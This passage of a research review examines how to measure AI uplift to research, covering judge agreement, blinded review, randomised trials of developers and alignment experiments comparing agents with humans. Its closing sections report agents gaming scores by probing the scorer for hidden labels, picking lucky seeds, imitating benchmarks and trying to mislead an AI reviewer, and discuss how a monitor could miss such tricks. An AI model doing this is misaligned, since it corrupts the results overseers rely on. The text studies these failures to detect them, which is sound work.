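The calculation assumes that every pair has a better member, that every judge is equally accurate on every pair, and that the judges' mistakes are independent and equally likely to favour either side. Real judging breaks all of these assumptions to some extent, usually in ways that make the numbers too optimistic.

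For example, suppose 36% of pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups. Judges would again agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but they would be right in 68% of pairs instead of 80%. The observed share would be 53.6%, and the study would need about 1,500 pairs.

Now suppose the judges agree on those 36% because they share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. Agreement is still 68%, but they are right only half the time, and no amount of data will help. Bowkis and colleagues raise this worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. High agreement is necessary for a useful panel of judges, but it cannot rule out a shared bias.

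All of this evidence concerns proposals for experiments. Conceptual research depends even more on judges, because there are fewer other ways to test it, and nothing in TASTE suggests that judges would agree more about it. Cooper and colleagues have started to collect expert ratings of conceptual arguments in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026).

### Scoring judgement by results

If experts can't agree, researchers can try to score judgement against a later outcome. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and reasoning. A model then read a summary of each paper's core idea and chose between pairs of papers, and its choices produced a ranking to compare with the one based on citations.

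Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all performed poorly, and about equally. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at how well the idea worked, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. *TastyBench* treats this correlation as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste, and concludes that the models of late 2025 did not have such taste. It does not firmly claim that they were worse than humans.

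The team suspects, with good reason, that citations are a flawed proxy. A paper can gain citations because its authors are famous, its code is easy to use, or many people work on the topic. A popular but flawed method will therefore get more citations than a sound one that few people notice. Citations would work even less well for alignment research, where an important argument may concern systems that do not exist yet and may appear only as a blog post.

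Experimental results are a better standard where they exist. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model chooses its experiments. The model gets a fixed research problem, designs an experiment, reads the result and designs the next one. The same separate coding agent implements every model's experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Under the paper's definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's experimental taste.

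Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. The human baseline was the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded this baseline by a factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

The TasteVal results look very different from the near-chance scores on TASTE, but the two tests measure different skills. A TasteVal problem comes with a score, and someone else has already decided it is worth solving. The models in TASTE had to predict which problems and plans other researchers would value, with no experimental feedback. A model could easily be excellent at choosing the next experiment but poor at choosing which project to pursue. The contrast fits the view that AI is strongest where people can check its work, though two benchmarks that tested different models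 can't establish that.

Even with clear scores, the choice of measure affects the conclusion. The best models' taste in TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, compared with every 14 months before. There was no acceleration in final performance, which gives a doubling time of 14.6 months. Where progress on a problem has slowed, a slightly better score may take much more computing to reach, so small gains in performance can look like large gains in efficiency.

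Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

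The 17-point gap is a reason not to substitute benchmark scores for reading the work. But hand-grading has the original problem, since the grades depend on what one organisation's staff consider good enough. It would be useful to know how often two graders independently give the same mark.

### Why judges shouldn't know who used AI

A larger study reduces random error but not judges' bias for or against AI. Suppose AI assistance makes no difference to quality, but in 20% of pairs the judges reject the AI-assisted work because they know AI was used. The AI-assisted work then wins half of the remaining 80% of pairs, or 40% overall. A study with 196 pairs would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and readers would wrongly conclude that AI makes research worse.

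A smaller bias could hide a real benefit. If the AI-assisted work is better in 60% of pairs, judges who are right 80% of the time will prefer it in 56%. If they also reject it on sight in 11% of pairs, that figure falls to about 50%, as if the AI had made no difference.

Blinded review, in which the judges don't know whether AI was involved, removes the most obvious source of this bias. The wording of a scoring scale could also introduce it. In TASTE, a 1 was described as a typical idea from a language model, a 2 as surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a human, and a 5 as the work of a full-time researcher. Nearly half of the 1,071 overall scores were 1s or 2s. The wording did little harm there because a model had written every proposal, but in a comparison of AI with human work, a scale like that would bias the scores against AI.

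Blinding is feasible for short documents. Baig and colleagues picked two proposals from a batch of 40 written by AI, made small changes to the style, and in December 2025 entered them in a real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either of them. Two proposals are too few to show much about average quality, but the selectors treated these the same as the rest.

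Judges can more easily recognise an author's style in a longer document. Researchers can hide style by paraphrasing everything into one format, but this may change what they are comparing. When Baig and colleagues matched the style of human and AI proposals in their side experiment, they worried that the format had favoured the AI by limiting which ideas would fit. The result did not change when they removed the pairs they suspected of this. Researchers can check the blinding in any study by asking judges to guess which work involved AI and seeing whether they do better than chance.

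AI judges need other precautions, because a model may favour text that resembles its own even without being told who wrote it. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Most of the effects had faded, including judges' preference for longer answers, but self-preference had grown stronger. An older finding that models prefer AI-written abstracts had reversed. Researchers should therefore measure biases in the judge they use, instead of correcting for them with figures from an earlier model.

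A model may also have seen the work before. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test of whether models can continue safety papers, which would mean little if they had memorised the papers. To check for this, models were also asked to name each paper's authors. For one paper, several models named four of the authors but missed a fifth with a distinctive name. The four belonged to the team behind an earlier, well-known study on the same subject, so the models had probably guessed from the topic rather than memorised the paper. Removing the names from a paper therefore doesn't fully hide who wrote it from a model that knows the field.

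Blinding is right for a study of whether AI helps. But someone deciding whether to rely on a safety assessment also needs the process-focused evaluation that Carlsmith describes, which depends on knowing who or what did the work.

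## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

When researchers decide for themselves whether to use AI, comparing those who do with those who don't cannot isolate the AI's effect, even if their work is judged perfectly. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) contains an example. Social scientists who had already adopted coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But when Anthropic gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted a coding agent, those researchers started 14% more projects over six months than a control group and did not submit or post more papers. The early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, or they may have had longer to learn the tools.

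### Assigning tasks or people at random

If a coin toss decides who gets AI, the two groups will be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody recorded. The results of the group without AI then show what the other group would have achieved without it. The difference between the two groups' average results estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, the value with AI minus the value without it. A trial can't measure the effect on any single project.

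The coin can assign either tasks or people. If it assigns tasks, each researcher does some with AI and some without, and differences between fast and slow researchers cancel out. If it assigns people, those differences remain as noise. Suppose n people do m tasks each, half of all the work is done with AI, and we measure times on a logarithmic scale. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of average times between people, and σₜ the standard deviation between tasks done by one person. The variance of the estimated effect is

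4(σₚ² + σₜ²/m) ÷ n if people are randomised, and

4σₜ² ÷ (nm) if tasks are randomised.

With 16 people, 15 tasks each, σₚ = 0.5 and σₜ = 0.8 (invented but plausible values), randomising people gives a margin of error 2.6 times as wide as randomising tasks. A trial that randomised people would need about 110 of them to match the precision of randomising tasks with 16. However many tasks they do, 16 people are still a small sample of researchers, which matters if AI helps some people much more than others.

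Randomising tasks works only if using AI on one task doesn't affect the next. A researcher who learns a useful technique from a model can apply it to a later task without AI, which makes the AI look less helpful than it was. The design also takes the list of tasks as given, so it misses any effect of AI on which projects people choose. That effect matters because alignment research depends heavily on choosing the right project, and only randomising people or whole teams can capture it.

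### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial that randomised tasks is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 software developers work on 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

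When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines but had to turn off even autocomplete if it relied on a language model. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code.

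Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Earlier trials mostly found that AI helped. In one, developers wrote a very simple web server 56% faster with AI, but such a task is unlike most professional work and probably resembles much of what the model saw in training. Studies in real workplaces counted lines of code or submitted changes and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI.

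They also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed to it and evidence against six, while the other ten remained unclear. Several of the likely explanations were specific to the setting, where experts worked to high standards on mature code they knew very well. The paper explicitly leaves open that AI speeds up other kinds of work. Writing a new alignment experiment from scratch is rather different from maintaining a million lines of old code.

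The trial leaves the general effect of early-2025 AI uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if the true effect varied as much between them as it does in medicine and economics. The 95% range ran from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed people down. The gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is more useful today than the 19% slowdown, because it gives reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed whichever model they use.

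Even in 2025, developers kept some tasks out of the trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to define, although AI might have sped them up more. The participant warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

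### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. The design was almost the same as in the first trial, but by then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time on their own.

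| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means developers finished faster with AI. Both follow-up intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either result. More seriously, METR distrusted both results because the tasks and developers in the trial were no longer typical.

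Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse, so the trial lost some of the people AI might have helped most. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse.

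Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had kept back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Assigning the remaining tasks at random still gives a valid estimate for those tasks, but it can understate how much time AI would save across all of the developers' work. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12.5 with it, a saving of 11%.

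Developers also abandoned some tasks after the tasks were randomly assigned, so the two sets of completed tasks were no longer alike. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people mostly give up on long tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without AI will be too short, and the AI will look less useful than it is.

Running agents in parallel with other work made it hard to define how long a task took. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took 70 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, so the developer could accurately report that AI increased the time by 17% or reduced it by 67%.

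Finally, some developers said that the quality of their code, tests or documentation differed when they used AI. METR's time estimates don't adjust for quality, so they understate AI's benefit if it leads people to write more thorough tests, and overstate it if it leads people to accept code they would have rejected had they written it themselves.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the public data to examine how much the tasks that developers didn't submit might matter. AI cut times by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the ones AI helped most, TFD calculated an overall saving of about 20%.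 This is not a corrected estimate, because TFD deliberately made generous assumptions and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. The times for the missing tasks can't be recovered from data on the submitted ones.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It considered the estimates likely to be a lower bound, but the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as they find it more useful.

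### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave all participants the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

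People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI. Counting only active human time also excludes the hours in which an agent works alone, if participants record their active time accurately.

But the 1.8 is the uplift from replacing one model with another, not from having AI at all. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task as they were without AI, the total uplift would be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, but we can't get the speedup over unaided work from the pilot. A chain of such comparisons could track progress from one model to the next without measuring how the first model compared with unaided work.

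A single task is also weak evidence about research in general, especially a task as well defined and automatically scored as making a script run faster. The measured speed-up from AI assistance also depends on what level of performance counts as finishing, as do TasteVal's efficiency scores.

### Trials that score the research itself

A few trials have tried to measure the quality of research, which is harder to measure than speed. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025). The teams tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers and looked for errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead with as little human guidance as possible.

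The AI-assisted teams reproduced the published results about as often as the human-only teams did, while the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the human-only teams. The human-only teams also found more major errors, on average 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams. AI assistance therefore seems to have made people worse at noticing serious errors.

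This is the closest any of these trials comes to measuring escaped errors, and the result is in the direction that Bowkis and colleagues would predict. But the teams did the work in 2024 with the versions of ChatGPT then available, and current agents can run a whole analysis themselves, so the 57-point gap is almost no guide to what an AI-led team could do now. The smaller gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams may have closed as well, but a better model would not necessarily close it. A better model should help if the teams missed errors because ChatGPT's suggestions were poor, but a more convincing one could make the problem worse if they missed them because they read the code less carefully when they had help. The trial doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

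Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared research ideas written by AI with ideas written by experts. They first ran an experiment with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, in which blinded reviewers judged the AI ideas to be more novel. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

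After the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas then scored higher on many measures, but this reversal is less certain than the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores. The 43 projects make at most 21 pairs of one AI idea and one human idea, and detecting a 60% preference would take 196 pairs with perfect judges. The drop is easier to detect because each idea is compared with its own earlier score.

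The experiment directly supports the worry that AI work can look better than it is. If the study had stopped after the first round of reviews, the AI's ideas would have appeared better than the human ones. Random assignment matters because, if researchers had picked the ideas themselves, the most able might have chosen the human ones, and their skill would have been mistaken for the quality of the ideas.

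The result may not hold for current models, since Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts at choosing experiments in Sherburn's TasteVal. But Si and colleagues' experiment required coming up with good ideas before anyone had tried them, and TASTE gives much less reason for optimism about that skill.

Anthropic's trial with social scientists used much newer tools, but its main outcomes were counts of projects and papers. The trial drew on a larger study that began with a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026. When Anthropic published the survey, the company raised the concern that the analytical choices an AI tends to make could shape how a whole field sees its subject. Counting papers or grading each one would not reveal this, because every paper might look reasonable on its own.

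The lack of extra papers is weak evidence that coding agents don't help. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, and offering people Claude Code changed what they did only modestly.

| Use of AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The trial therefore measures the effect of offering people a tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it. If 10% of researchers use AI only because of the offer, and AI raises the number of papers they write by half, the average for the whole group rises by only 5%. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. The actual dilution was probably less severe, because some people who would have used a chatbot anyway will have switched to a more capable agent. Still, a real benefit to the people who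 took up the tool could easily have gone unnoticed.

The 14% increase in projects started is also hard to interpret. It could mean that more papers will appear next year, or that agents make it easy to start projects that nobody finishes. A longer follow-up would help settle this.

### A harm that measures of output miss

All of these trials assess finished work, but AI could also leave people with a poorer understanding of what they have made. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (January 2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library. They spent up to 35 minutes writing two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could read their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

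The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). People without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, and Anthropic suggests this is how they learned.

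A trial that measured only speed and whether the code worked would have suggested that AI made little difference. The loss would appear later, when the same engineers had to check AI-written code. In alignment research, it could lead to escaped errors. A researcher who let an agent build an honesty test might deliver a good test on time, but be less able to notice that the next test's questions had leaked into the training data.

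How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four participants who handed over the whole task averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may simply be people who learn faster. Finding out whether asking for explanations prevents the loss would take another trial that randomly assigns how participants use AI.

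Participants took the quiz a few minutes after the task, so the trial is weak evidence about skills months later. They were also learning something new, and a senior researcher who uses AI for familiar work may lose less skill. The assistant was a chat window beside the code, not an agent that does the whole job. People may do even less of the thinking themselves with an agent, but this trial didn't test that.

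A loss of skill can also distort trials that randomise tasks. If months of AI use make developers slower at the tasks they do without AI, the AI appears to save more time than it would have before their skills declined. Trials that randomise people avoid this only if the control group has kept its skills by working without AI.

### Threats to validity

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies, mostly on biology, software, security and education. They found that several standard assumptions of randomised trials are hard to meet when the treatment is an AI system.

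A company can update a model during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One expert described a model that could run code when the team designed its experiment but later, under the same name, began to refuse. If everybody gets the update at the same time, the trial still measures the effect of a changing product over those months. If some participants get it before others, the people in the AI group are no longer receiving the same treatment. The developer could prevent this by guaranteeing access to one fixed version until the trial ends, which researchers can request but not enforce.

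The control group may also use AI. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug elsewhere, participants with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI as effectively as the treated group does, the measured effect shrinks to three quarters of its true size, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many people to detect it. Researchers have tried locked-down laptops, monitoring, and amnesties in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. In longer trials, the comparison can shift even when nobody cheats, because normal AI use changes. Among the social scientists whom Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026, so the meaning of "without AI" changed during the trial.

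Researchers have to decide what "without AI" means in a trial, since search engines now include AI answers and code editors have offered some form of autocomplete for years. A trial might compare an agent with a bare text editor, last year's chatbot or a human assistant, and each comparison would give a different uplift. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which tools the AI replaces and choose the comparison that fits the decision they want to inform.

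Participants differ in how well they use AI. One expert expected a novice to gain little, but thought the same person might do much better after six months of practice. A trial can therefore underestimate how much AI will help people once they have learned to use it. Researchers can train everyone beforehand or divide experienced users evenly between the groups. Becker and colleagues gave their developers basic training in Cursor, which only 44% of them had used before.

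Researchers also cannot hide from participants whether they are using AI. Participants who expect it to help may try harder with it, or give up sooner without it. Blinding the judges removes a source of bias in scoring, but it does not prevent this difference in effort.

Small samples are the most familiar threat. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for designing and reporting such trials. One sets the threshold for new causal claims at p < 0.005 instead of the usual p < 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants at 80% power. By that threshold, much of the evidence from the trials described so far is tentative.

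| Result | p | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers took 19% longer with AI (Becker and colleagues) | about 0.03, from the interval | No |
| Human-only teams found more major errors than AI-assisted teams (Brodeur and colleagues) | 0.017 | No |
| Human-only teams reproduced more results than AI-led teams (Brodeur and colleagues) | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Engineers with AI scored lower on the quiz (Anthropic) | 0.01 | No |

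Only one result meets the 0.005 threshold, and it is the one most clearly out of date. That threshold is stricter than most fields require, and the other results still have some value as evidence, but they need replication before they can be treated as settled.

Kelly and colleagues also want the strength of a claim to depend on how far others can check it. At the lowest of their four levels, researchers disclose what they did. They then share their data and code, have an independent party verify that the code produces the reported results, and finally test whether the findings hold under new analyses or with new data. Verification matters for trials too, since around a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. Reports from AI companies often don't meet even the lowest level. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues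 complained that these reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

Even a well-reported result goes out of date as new models come out. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a trial requires new participants, because people who have done a task once will do it faster the second time.

### No trial of alignment research yet

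No published trial appears to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to do alignment research with or without AI. METR's pilot comes closest because its participants worked on a fine-tuning script, and alignment researchers often fine-tune models. But the participants were trying to make the script run faster, which is useful for any AI research, and all of them had access to AI.

For trials with short tasks, recruiting researchers is probably a bigger obstacle than money. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having engineers complete 50 one-hour tasks with AI would cost about $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. A large company or a government institute could afford that. But alignment is a small field, and experienced researchers who take part in a trial have less time for research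 that the organisers presumably also want done.

Many of these researchers would also refuse to work without AI, for the same reasons as METR's developers. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a month without it would mean going back to a way of working the company has largely abandoned. The trial might then measure how well people cope with losing their tools more than what AI adds to research. In a small field, people in the two groups would probably know each other and share ideas and code, so some of the benefits of AI would spread to the control group.

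Whole research projects take months, and the models change during that time. Trials of whole projects also need judges to compare the results. If the AI-assisted project is better in 60% of pairs and each judge is right 80% of the time, a trial needs 544 pairs, or 1,088 projects, to detect the difference. At four months per project, the length of an Anthropic fellowship, that is about 360 years of researchers' time.

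Trials of short, clearly defined tasks avoid most of this cost, and could measure whether AI helps alignment researchers write an experiment or find a bug. They would not measure how AI affects choosing questions or interpreting results, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous errors. For experimental projects, researchers could at least carry out the ideas and score them again, as Si and colleagues did, but conceptual research often can't be checked this way.

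## Experiments that compare AI agents with human alignment researchers

Without a trial of alignment researchers, the closest evidence comes from experiments that give AI agents and people the same alignment problem and compare their scores. These experiments test whether agents can replace people on that problem but don't measure uplift. Researchers at Anthropic published one in April 2026 and a larger one in August. In both, the agents scored much higher than the people, but the people worked under tighter restrictions.

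### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment, by Wen and colleagues, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A good training method lets the stronger model learn from the weak model's labels without copying the mistakes in them.

In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher was a small version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was a newer version about eight times as large. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

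PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher).

Each term is a score on test questions. The strong ceiling is the student's score when it learns from correct labels instead of the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

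Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. They cost about $18,000 in model use and computing. In the invented example, the humans' best student would get 64.6% of the questions right and the agents' best would get 79.4%.

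The agents had far more working time, though not necessarily a larger budget. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in the August experiment, the two researchers' time would have cost about $17,000.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the humans' code. The humans' 0.23 therefore measures how well earlier methods work after careful tuning. Two people with a week to try their own ideas might have done better, and a team that hadn't built the agents would have been a more convincing baseline.

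Wen and colleagues also report that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. However, they give no figures, and people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked. Some inferred the labels for the five questions they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

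In another case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds (the starting numbers for the random parts of training), kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task that asked whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests.

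All of this is metric gaming, because the score went up without any progress on supervising a stronger model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

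According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Even without those entries, the best score will be partly luck when agents can score as many methods as they like on the same questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods, so it can't give an unbiased score for the winner.

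### Little sign of a gain in production

New problems are a better test of the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. On coding it reached 0.47, still about twice the human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

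Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so this test apparently didn't include the method that reached 0.97.

They suspect that they applied the method badly. It relies on the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, but they measured those preferences only through a one-word choice between "A" and "B", and the preferences they got were too weak to be useful. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

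The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". That describes this one attempt fairly, but the attempt tested only one method and measured preferences crudely, so it can't show that the agents' methods generally fail on larger models. So far, 800 hours of agent research have produced an excellent score on small models but no demonstrated benefit for a real product.

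### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment, by Chen and colleagues, used several scores for each problem, which made gaming harder. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open models. For each failure, they worked to improve three to five benchmarks. The score on one benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

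The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore can't get a good score by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

In an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another, making the model worse.

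Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a hidden benchmark, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests behaviour over several turns of conversation. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The method chosen for further testing also did better in almost all of the Petri audits, and its gains persisted on the larger models. These results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than those of the April experiment.

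However, the hidden benchmark isn't a perfect safeguard. The prompt injection method closed 69% of the gap on it, which would have counted as a pass, but failed on two related benchmarks.

A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard lowered the score to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The difference is within the margin of error, so the benchmark gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard apparently didn't improve honesty any further. The pattern for prompt injection was similar.

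The methods made models somewhat worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their tests were so small that drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could go undetected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In the current version of the paper, the researchers therefore claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

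A monitoring system checked all 1,601 methods for cheating and caught 39 cases (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded from their reported results. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some cases fell into more than one group.

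The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so the monitor might miss tricks that the research agents also wouldn't recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that future agents might.

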